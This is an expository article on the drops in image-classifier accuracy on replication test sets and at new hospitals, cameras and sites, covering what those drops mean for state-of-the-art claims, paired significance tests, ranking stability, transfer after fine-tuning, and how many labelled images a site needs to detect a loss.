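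| Model | Type | Whole images | Object crops | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 75.4% | 59.7% | 15.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | Trained on images with text | 89.0% | 71.4% | 17.6 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 88.3% | 63.7% | 24.6 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.4% | 58.0% | 33.5 |

EVA-02 was the most accurate of the four on whole images and the least accurate on the crops. Volkov and colleagues suggest that the supervised models did worse because they had trained on whole ImageNet pictures, while multimodal models learn from more varied material. This fits the earlier findings about CLIP, but the models also differ in design and size, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap in accuracy comes from the training images.

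## What do the drops imply for claimed state-of-the-art gains?

EVA-02's poor results on object crops show that the best model on one set of images may not be the best on another. A claim of a state-of-the-art result, meaning the best published score on a benchmark, can concern a model's accuracy, its rank among other models, or the size of its improvement over them. The replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cast the most doubt on the published accuracies, largely supported the rankings, and gave mixed evidence about the improvements.

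### Accuracy and rank

Every model scored lower on the replication test sets, and Recht and colleagues equate the drop in accuracy for common networks on CIFAR-10 with several years of progress. A published score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will be right on new images, even when researchers have carefully matched them to the old ones.

The models' ranking changed much less than their accuracy. In the 2019 study, 13 of the 34 CIFAR-10 models kept the same rank, and none of the 67 ImageNet models moved by more than five places. The order of the top four ImageNet models did change, but these four are two network designs, each implemented in both TensorFlow and PyTorch.

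| Model | Original accuracy (rank) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, TensorFlow | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| PNASNet, PyTorch | 82.7% (2) | 72.1% (4) |
| NASNet, TensorFlow | 82.7% (3) | 72.2% (2) |
| NASNet, PyTorch | 82.5% (4) | 72.2% (1) |

The first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but these changes mean very little because all four scores on the new images are within about 0.1 points of each other and each has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 points. The original ranking was hardly more reliable, since PNASNet led NASNet by about 0.2 points in either library and two versions of the same design differed by just as much.

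Differences between versions of the same model can be larger than that. Recht and colleagues tested the same Wide ResNet design from two code repositories, which scored 95.9% and 95.0% on CIFAR-10. Someone who compared a new technique with the weaker version could report a gain of almost a percentage point that had nothing to do with the technique.

The choice of metric also affects the rank of closely matched models. A 152-layer ResNet ranked 21st by top-1 accuracy on both the original images and ImageNetV2, but by top-5 accuracy it rose from 22nd on the original images to 14th on ImageNetV2.

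### Is the gain larger than chance?

Many claimed improvements are only a few tenths of a percentage point. For example, adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised accuracy by 0.12 points on the 10,000 old images (12 more correct answers) and by about 1.6 points on the 2,021 new ones (about 33 more). The text of the 2018 paper gives the second gain as about 1.5 points.

The simplest way to judge such a gain treats the two scores as if they came from separate random samples of n images. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for their difference is about

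1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

For the two Shake-Shake networks, the margin is about 0.5 points on the old images and 1.7 points on the new ones. Both gains are smaller than these margins, so by this test neither is distinguishable from zero.

But the two networks labelled the same images, and this test ignores that. If a test set happens to contain many hard pictures, both scores fall, and most of the effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the images on which exactly one model is right. If the first model alone is right on b images and the second alone on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its margin of error is about

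1.96 × √(b + c) / n

Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference in accuracy. The more mistakes the two models share, the fewer images only one of them gets right (b + c), and the more precise the comparison.

Recht and colleagues give intervals for each model's accuracy, not for paired differences, so the number of shared mistakes used here is an assumption. On the new images, the network without Cutout made about 174 mistakes and the one with Cutout about 141. Suppose that 100 of these were on the same images. Then Cutout corrected 74 mistakes and introduced 41 new ones, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √115, or about 21 images. The gain of 33 images is clearly larger than chance would produce. About 20 shared mistakes would be enough for the gain to exceed the margin, and the networks in the study shared many of their errors.

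The gain on the old images is smaller than the margin of error even in a paired comparison. The two networks made about 300 and 288 mistakes on those images, a gain of 12. If they shared 200 mistakes, pairing would reduce the margin from about 47 images to 27, still more than twice the gain. At that rate of disagreement, a test set would need about 50,000 images before a gain of 0.12 percentage points exceeded the paired margin, and about 150,000 before it exceeded the unpaired one.

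Even a clear result from a paired test has two limits. Recht and colleagues mentioned this pair of networks because its gain on the new images was unusually large, and some pair will always stand out among 30 models. The test also compares two trained networks rather than two techniques. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it gives a slightly different network. When they retrained a VGG network, its accuracy on the new images changed from 85.3% to 84.9%, which they attribute to this randomness.

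Cross-validation gives a rough idea of how much scores vary for the best Shake-Shake network. On five splits of CIFAR-10, the version with Cutout scored between 97.16% and 97.40%. That range is twice the 0.12 points that Cutout added on the original test set, although some of the variation comes from the different test images.

To find out whether a technique helps, researchers therefore need to train several networks with it and several without. If scores typically varied by 0.15 points between training runs, five runs of each version would leave a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the difference between the averages, so researchers could easily miss a true gain of 0.12 points.

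Ranking a whole list of models takes even more images than comparing two, because every close pair must be ordered correctly. *PubTables-v2* (2025) measured this effect for a different task, extracting tables from document pages. It ranked models on 7,680 test items, then checked how often the order stayed the same in 1,000 random subsamples of each of several sizes. With 63 items, about 90% of all pairwise comparisons agreed with the full ranking, but only 67% of comparisons between models adjacent in that ranking did. The complete order was the same in fewer than 1% of the subsamples with 63 items, and in only 33% of those with 4,000. Two rankings can therefore have a high overall correlation even when it is quite uncertain which model is best.

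### Do gains grow on new images?

Gains on the original test sets correspond to larger percentage-point gains on the new ones, because the slopes are above 1. This is less true on other scales. The table compares three better models with ordinary ResNets.

| Comparison | Test set | Lead in points | Reduction in error rate | Lead on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout over ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 55% | 0.38 |
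| | CIFAR-10.1 | 7.8 | 53% | 0.43 |
| DARC over ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 48% | 0.31 |
| | CIFAR-10.1 | 4.3 | 29% | 0.21 |
| PNASNet over ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 6.8 | 28% | 0.24 |
| | ImageNetV2 | 8.9 | 24% | 0.25 |

The Shake-Shake network's lead over ResNet-110 more than doubled in percentage points on the new images because both networks made roughly 2.3 times as many mistakes there. Its error rate was lower than ResNet-110's by about the same proportion on both test sets. DARC's lead also grew in percentage points, but its reduction in the error rate shrank from 48% to 29%. A paper could therefore describe DARC's improvement as larger on the new images if it reported percentage points, or much smaller if it reported the proportional reduction in errors.

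The lead in percentage points shows how many mistakes a user would avoid by switching models. Switching to the Shake-Shake network would avoid 78 mistakes per 1,000 new images, compared with 36 per 1,000 old ones. For a researcher who wants to know whether a technique works as well on new images as on old ones, the percentage reduction in errors is more informative, because the lead in points tends to grow whenever the images get harder. By that measure, the replications support the claim that most of the progress was real, but not that it was greater than the benchmarks had suggested.

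### Rankings on less similar images

Rankings that hold on ImageNetV2 may not hold on other kinds of images. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ResNet-50 networks on ImageNetV2 and on sets less similar to ImageNet. Each network had learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels, by a different published method. The researchers added a final layer to each network, trained that layer on ImageNet's labels, and tested the networks on the other image sets without further training.

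The networks scored 13 to 15 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, and the top three networks stayed in the same order. One method, Barlow Twins, fell from fourth to seventh, though the differences were again tiny. It scored 59.6%, and the networks ranked fourth to sixth scored between 59.7% and 59.8%.

The order changed much more on ImageNet-Sketch, which has roughly 50,000 drawings, and on ImageNet Rendition, which has 30,000 pictures in various styles. DINO and SwAV, the two best methods on ImageNet, came seventh and eighth on Rendition, and in the reverse order on Sketch. MoCo was 0.7 points behind DINO on ImageNet but came first on Rendition and Sketch, where it beat DINO by 5.5 and 6.9 points. With so many test images, chance cannot explain leads of that size.

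Ozbulak and colleagues note that most new methods of this kind improve ImageNet accuracy by only about 1 point over their predecessors. On 50,000 images, a 1-point gain is about twice the unpaired margin of error, so it probably isn't due to chance in the choice of test images. But it may not hold for other kinds of image. Ozbulak and colleagues explore combining the scores on ImageNet and its variants into one metric to make comparisons fairer. A combined score would reward methods that do well on several kinds of image but hide which kind a model classifies poorly.

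Models can keep their order on harder images. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tested whether classifiers change order on an especially difficult pairing with backgrounds. Among pairs of classifiers in which one had a reliable lead, 127 on one image set and 79 on another, it counted no reversals. A few pairs changed order, but not by enough to meet the study's criterion. On the second image set, accuracy on the hardest pairing had a correlation of 0.93 with ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.87 over all the combinations tested.

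Wrong labels can also have less effect on rankings than on accuracy. Guo examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Of its pictures from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label. Scoring against the corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.2. It moved models in the top ten by up to two places, which is still enough to change which model is called the best.

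*The Benchmarking Epistemology* reviews work on alternatives to ImageNet and also finds large drops in accuracy but stable rankings. It adds that rankings are largely consistent across top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy, though finer comparisons depend on the metric. But for models that learn from images and text, *LOVM* (2023) found that ranking by ImageNet accuracy, which gives the same order for every task, misses changes in order from one dataset to another.

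### Does progress on ImageNet help with other tasks?

People rarely need a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. More often, they take a network trained on ImageNet and continue training it on their own labelled images, which is called fine-tuning. A better ImageNet score helps them only if it leads to better results after fine-tuning.

Kornblith and others tested this in 2019 with 16 ImageNet models and 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on these datasets too, and the relation was roughly linear. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 datasets consisted of pictures collected from the web, often by keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much like ImageNet.

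They therefore chose six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 network designs with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the training settings extensively for each. Across the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks, but much of that trend came from the oldest and weakest networks. The table gives the slope of the trend among networks above 70% on ImageNet, with each task's metric converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

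| Dataset | Task | Gain per extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Classify protein images | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify 15 kinds of animal | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Identify plant diseases | 0.02 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify satellite images | 0.00 |

By these slopes, a network 10 points better on ImageNet would gain about 1 point on the camera-trap pictures and almost nothing on the last three tasks. The correlations were weak, between 0.05 and 0.44, so the individual slopes are uncertain.

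A flat line could mean that a task is too easy, as even a mediocre ImageNet model can reach 99% on MNIST. To check this, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt used tasks from Kaggle competitions, where the winning entries show how much improvement is possible. In the eye-disease competition, the score measured agreement with clinicians' grades, with larger penalties for larger errors and 1 for perfect agreement. The winner scored 0.936 with extra data, altered training images and a combination of several models. When the researchers used larger images, more data and more alterations, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 only 0.890. Altering colours and shapes in the training images by itself raised the score by about 0.03, so the task still had room for improvement, but better ImageNet designs did not raise the score.

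These results do not contradict the steep lines on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. In the replications, researchers tested unchanged models on the same classes and similar pictures. A fine-tuned network has also learned from the new task's images, which can make up for lower ImageNet accuracy. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also describe a 2021 study of 500 network designs, in which ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on other datasets poorly when the networks were trained from scratch, but better when they were fine-tuned from ImageNet. The camera-trap and protein results show that some tasks do benefit, but six datasets are too few to say which kinds.

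Higher ImageNet accuracy can be unhelpful for tasks other than classification. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compared networks' estimates of how much a distorted picture differs from the original with people's ratings. On one set of pictures, shallow ResNets and those stopped early in training matched people's ratings best, although deeper and fully trained networks classify ImageNet more accurately. One possible reason is that a good classifier learns to ignore small changes that leave the object the same, while people who rate picture quality notice them.

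### What a claim of a new best result should report

Most of these problems have inexpensive remedies. A paper that claims a new best result should report:

1. The number of test images, and a paired confidence interval for the difference from the strongest earlier model.
2. The average and spread over several training runs of both models, using the same code and training images apart from the new technique.
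3. How many versions the researchers scored on the test set before choosing one.
4. The error rates of both models, from which readers can calculate the gain in points and the relative reduction in mistakes.
5. Results on a replication test set, and on some less similar images if the claim extends beyond the benchmark.
6. Accuracy on corrected labels next to the original score, as Guo recommends.
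7. Results after fine-tuning on practical tasks, if the paper claims that the model is a better starting point for them.

Publishing the trained model and its prediction for every test image would let others calculate paired intervals. It would also help with what Recht and colleagues call statistical reproducibility, which means testing a model on new data instead of rerunning its code on the original data.

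## What happens when image classifiers move to new hospitals, cameras and sites?

The replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tested classifiers that nobody was relying on, and the researchers made the new pictures as similar to the old ones as they could. When a hospital adopts a classifier developed elsewhere, the scanner, the patients and the staff's routines may all differ at once. A hospital therefore can't use the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to predict how much accuracy it will lose. Measuring that loss requires external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data.

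### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, cited the CIFAR-10 study as a reason to doubt that medical classifiers would work equally well in other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect signs of pneumonia, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

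They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | AUC on new patients from the training hospitals | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
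|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from one of the two large hospitals did clearly worse on X-rays from the other. Their smaller drops in performance on the Indiana X-rays could be due to chance, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's, which inflated the 0.931. If we randomly pair X-rays with and without pneumonia from the combined test set, about 73% of the pairs will have a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score would get all those pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a program would reach an AUC of 0.861. Within each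 hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it was no worse at ranking patients in Indiana, where it scored 0.815.

Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

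To test whether pneumonia networks use such cues, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
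| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored at the two training hospitals, but their scores in Indiana fell below that of the balanced network. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of existing hospitals, because the researchers changed only how common pneumonia was at each training hospital.

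Training a network for a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell every time which of the two an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

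*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which the COVID-19 X-rays and the normal ones came from different databases. When the network was tested with normal X-rays from a database it had not trained on, it still detected 96% of the COVID-19 cases but also labelled practically every normal X-ray as COVID-19. It had probably learned to recognise the database that supplied its normal training images and to classify all other X-rays as COVID-19.

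### When the ranking holds but the cut-off fails

A high AUC does not guarantee that a classifier will be useful at a new hospital. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a clinic needs a cut-off above which the model reports a finding. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show how differently a model's ranking and its cut-off can perform. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays, chose cut-offs using other NIH X-rays, and tested the networks at Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

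One of the networks, a DenseNet-121, ranked patients almost as well at Stanford as at NIH, with an average AUC of 0.824 against 0.857 over the eight findings labelled at both. In Hanoi, its average over ten findings was higher than at NIH (0.893 against 0.829). The researchers attribute this to better labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

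The cut-offs transferred badly. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the DenseNet's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) fell from 42.4% at NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases. For an enlarged heart, its sensitivity fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Yet its AUC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both conditions. This can happen if every patient's score is lower at the new hospital. The sickest patients still have the highest scores, but few of those scores reach the old cut-off.

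Some sensitivities rose. The other network, a vision transformer, detected 70.0% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) at Stanford, compared with 49.5% at NIH, but missed every case of oedema. Averaging over all the findings would have hidden both changes.

### From sensitivity to missed cases

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that affects 1% of them, so 100 people have it. A classifier with 95% sensitivity misses 5 of them. If its sensitivity falls to 88% at a new site, it misses 12, or 2.4 times as many. Those 7 extra mistakes among 10,000 people lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points.

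The rate of false alarms can change even more than the rate of missed cases. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a model correctly clears. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for finding neck fractures. Its sensitivity stayed at about 85% in a group of older trauma patients, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. If the screening classifier's specificity fell by the same amount, the number of false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people would rise from 594 to 2,970. Combined with that classifier's fall in sensitivity, this would reduce the share of positive results that are correct from about 14% to 3%.

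*Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* (2021) tested a classifier on pictures taken by a swallowed camera. With the same cut-off, sensitivity for significant abnormalities fell from 97.2% on the researchers' own test images to 89.7% on 256,591 external images, and specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%. These rates are per image, and the camera takes many pictures of each patient, so they do not directly measure how many patients would be missed.

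A classifier's positive results can be correct less often at another hospital, even if its sensitivity is unchanged. Zech and colleagues set a separate cut-off at each hospital so that a network trained at Mount Sinai would detect 95% of pneumonia cases both there and at NIH. Its positive results were correct 48% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4% of the time at NIH. Most of the difference arose because pneumonia was rarer at NIH. If specificity had stayed the same, the NIH figure would still have been about 2%.

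A missed case does not always harm the patient, because a doctor may notice what the classifier missed or the next screening may catch the disease in time. Both Zech et al. and Chapagai et al. tested their networks on stored X-rays, so they measured mistakes but not their effects on patients.

### New scanners, new dates and hidden duplicates

Scanners affect tissue images as well as X-rays. On the Camelyon17 slides, classifiers that were equally accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from useless to excellent at a new one. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern for a model that identifies how a lab preserved a tissue sample.

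| Source of slides | Scanner | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical University of Munich (training site) | Leica GT 450 DX | 89% | 0.94 |
| TCGA, a public cancer collection | Leica AT2 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Augsburg | Philips | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH | 50% | 0.72 |

The model performed fairly well on slides from another Leica scanner but not on slides from other manufacturers' scanners. The researchers' conclusion that the shift depends strongly on the scanner is plausible, but each scanner's slides came from a different source, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of local staining or patients. Scanning the same slides on several machines would isolate the scanner's effect.

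*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in classifying chest X-rays, also cautions against attributing the difference between its internal and external scores to the hospital alone. The external images differed in resolution and brightness, and the organisers had selected them to include more of certain findings.

Performance can also fall within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed with, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a set that ran until January 2022. The periods overlap, so time is only one possible reason for the drop.

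An external test can be too easy if some of its images are not really new. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain tumour classifiers, found that 71.8% of the 5,941 scans in a supposedly separate collection nearly duplicated scans in its main dataset. After the researchers removed the duplicates, the model that had done best in validation scored 77.6%, a fall of nearly 18 points.

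*A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) distinguishes tests on later data, new places, new devices and new populations. A classifier that does well on one of these tests may still do poorly on another. For example, it can work well in a distant hospital that uses the same scanner, but fail when its own hospital buys a new scanner.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

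A classifier can also fail to help patients because it gives no result for their images. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to Fudzilla. Google installed a system in eleven Thai clinics to check photographs of the retina for this damage. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the clinics and interviewed the nurses who used the system.

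In Thailand, a screening system for diabetic retinopathy required better images than clinics could always provide. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected because of quality thresholds, and that poor lighting, limited connectivity and disrupted workflows affected the screening.

These rejections do not lower accuracy if researchers count only the images the system accepts. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore consider accuracy together with coverage, the share of inputs on which a classifier gives an answer. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95% of the images it accepts. If it rejects 8% of images, it correctly classifies about 87% of the total. If it rejects 39%, that share falls to about 58%. Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing,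 but someone still has to examine the patient.

The same kind of screening can also be accurate under working conditions. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a prospective study in which a deep-learning system assessed 7,651 patients as they came in to nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. This is better evidence about everyday use than a test on stored photographs, although accuracy alone does not show how many cases the system missed.

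### Wildlife cameras and fabric catalogues

Similar problems arise outside medicine. A wildlife camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, so a classifier can learn to associate the background with the animals that often pass there. That association may be wrong at another camera. *Accuracy on the Line* tested classifiers on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. For networks trained only on wildlife photographs, accuracy at the cameras used in training was a poor predictor of accuracy at new ones.

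In *From Benchmark to Deployment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the commercial task of identifying from a photograph how a fabric was made. Their collection has 10,316 photographs of 14 fabric types, such as jersey, twill and satin. They found that about 29% of the test images were identical to training images, and that these duplicates had raised accuracy from about 86% to 91%. After removing the duplicates, they tested a network on 2,928 photographs whose content appeared only in archival batches. Many of these showed measuring rulers or had unusual framing, unlike the training photographs.

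| Method | Accuracy on archival photographs | Share of samples the network could label alone at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.0% | 1.6% |
| Training with strong changes of scale and framing | 64.0% | 7.4% |
| The same training, with predictions averaged over three central crops | 72.8% | 32.7% |

Better training and testing methods clearly raised accuracy on the archival test. Li and colleagues give the total improvement as 13.5 points, although the averages in their table differ by 14.8. The same type of network scored 85.5% on ordinary photographs and 58.0% on the archival test, but the difference can't be attributed to the change in images alone, because the archival test covered only seven of the fabric types, and those may be harder to tell apart. The study had no matching set of ordinary photographs of the same seven types, and it names such a comparison as the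 next step.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Li and colleagues designed the crops to remove rulers and other distractions at the edges, but averaging several predictions can raise accuracy on ordinary photographs too. Testing both methods on ordinary and archival photographs of the same fabrics would show how much of the gain came from reducing the effect of the shift.

### How large are the losses, and how often does performance hold?

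Reviews suggest that most medical classifiers lose some performance at new sites and a minority lose a lot. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. In 60 of the studies, the fall was 10% or less. Suleman and colleagues cite a review of 86 algorithms in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

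Suleman and colleagues' review covers January 2022 to June 2025, but only six studies met its criteria, and only four of those reported AUC both internally and externally. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but so few studies give weak support for a general estimate. The largest fall in specificity came from the neck-fracture study, which compared 50 patients with fractures and 50 without.

The reviews probably don't represent all medical classifiers. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 records and excluded 211 at the first stage because those studies had no external validation. Nobody knows whether the untested models would have lost more accuracy, but researchers who expect a poor result have less reason to run the test.

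Several models kept most or all of their performance. Suleman and colleagues report that a network that classifies cancer that has spread to the bones scored 92.3% internally and 91.1% at other hospitals, and they think training on scans from several centres may have helped. In another study they review, varying the training scans by adding computer-generated lesions raised a multiple-sclerosis network's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933, close to its internal AUC of 0.95.

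*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model that was 96.4% accurate internally and 98.2% accurate on scans from a hospital in Jammu, India. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that, in a test on British data, Google's breast-cancer system found slightly more cancers than the usual examinations, with fewer false positives, but that clinics were not yet using it to diagnose patients.

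For age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, the meta-analysis *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) found an average sensitivity of 91% in nine studies with external validation and 90% in five without. Because the two groups of studies tested different models, this is weaker evidence that performance holds than a comparison of the same models on internal and external data. If the externally validated models were better to begin with, the averages could be similar even if each of those models lost sensitivity on external data.

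### Losses that an average hides

A small average loss in accuracy can hide a large loss for some patients. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* describes algorithms that were almost 10 percent less accurate at other sites than where they were developed. At the Boston site, they were also more accurate for white patients than for Black patients.

Skin colour can affect performance directly when the images show skin. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a study of programs that trace the outline of a skin lesion. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the correct outline, the average score was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin. Tracing an outline is a different task from classifying a lesion, but a classifier trained mostly on light skin could have the same weakness.

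Networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays, even though X-rays do not show skin colour, according to research that Suleman and colleagues summarise. Diagnostic networks that relied less on such demographic cues kept their accuracy better in new settings. Race can therefore act like the hospital's metal tokens in the pneumonia study, as a cue that improves accuracy where the network trained but causes errors elsewhere.

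A fall in overall sensitivity can mask a much larger fall in one group of patients. In the screening example, suppose that 20 of the 100 people with the disease belong to one group, and that sensitivity for the other 80 falls only from 95% to 94%. If overall sensitivity falls to 88%, sensitivity in the smaller group must have fallen to 64%. That group would account for about 7 of the 12 missed cases, despite making up only a fifth of the people with the disease. A validation study with 100 cases would also measure this loss imprecisely, because with only 20 patients from the group, the 95% confidence interval around 64% would run from roughly 43% to 85%.

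## How can accuracy be checked before and during deployment?

A hospital can estimate how well a classifier will work on its patients by testing it on a random sample of the hospital's own images. Experts label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers, and staff then count the classifier's mistakes. This method requires no assumption about how the hospital's images differ from the developer's, but labeling takes time and money.

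### How many labelled images does a site need?

Consider a classifier with a published accuracy of 90% that is really 85% accurate at a new site. The site raises an alarm if the 95% confidence interval around its local score lies entirely below 90%. With 200 images, the interval extends about 5 percentage points either way, so the alarm would sound only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the site needs roughly

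n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

images, where p is the new accuracy and d is the drop, both written as fractions. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 raises the chance of an alarm from 50% to 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 400. For a fall from 90% to 88%, it is about 2,100. Both figures assume that the images are independent, so 400 X-rays from 100 patients would tell the site less than 400 X-rays from 400 patients.

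Checking accuracy on a rare class requires labelling far more images. By the same formula, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes about 400 images, but only images that show the disease count. If 1% of patients have the disease, the site would have to label about 40,000 randomly chosen images to find 400 cases.

A site can reduce this work by labelling a larger share of the images that the classifier scores as suspicious, then weighting the results to match the full set of patients. It must still label many of the images that the classifier cleared, because those include the missed cases.

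Accuracy can also change after the first test, so the site has to repeat the test. With 400 new images a month, the rule above would give a false alarm in about 1.5% of months if accuracy stayed at 90%. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in six. It is therefore sensible to respond to a single alarm by labeling more images before withdrawing the classifier.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

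Unlabelled images cost much less than labelled ones, and there are several methods for estimating accuracy from them. The simplest uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. If these probabilities were right, a classifier with an average confidence of 85% would be correct on about 85% of images.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so researchers first calibrate them by adjusting the probabilities until average confidence matches accuracy on old labelled images. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that one adjustment for all classes works badly when some are rare, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence.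 They report that it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

Calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate sensitivity, but small errors in them can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 10,000 images, with an average disease probability of 80%, and clears the rest, with an average probability of 0.2%. These probabilities imply 80 detected cases and about 20 missed ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%. If the true average among the cleared images is 0.4%, the classifier misses about 40 cases and its sensitivity is 67%.

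*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy from a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the old images, the threshold is set so that 10% of those images fall below it. If 18% of the new images fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on them is 82%. The method does not identify which images are mislabeled, and it works only if the share of new images below the threshold matches the share that the classifier mislabels.

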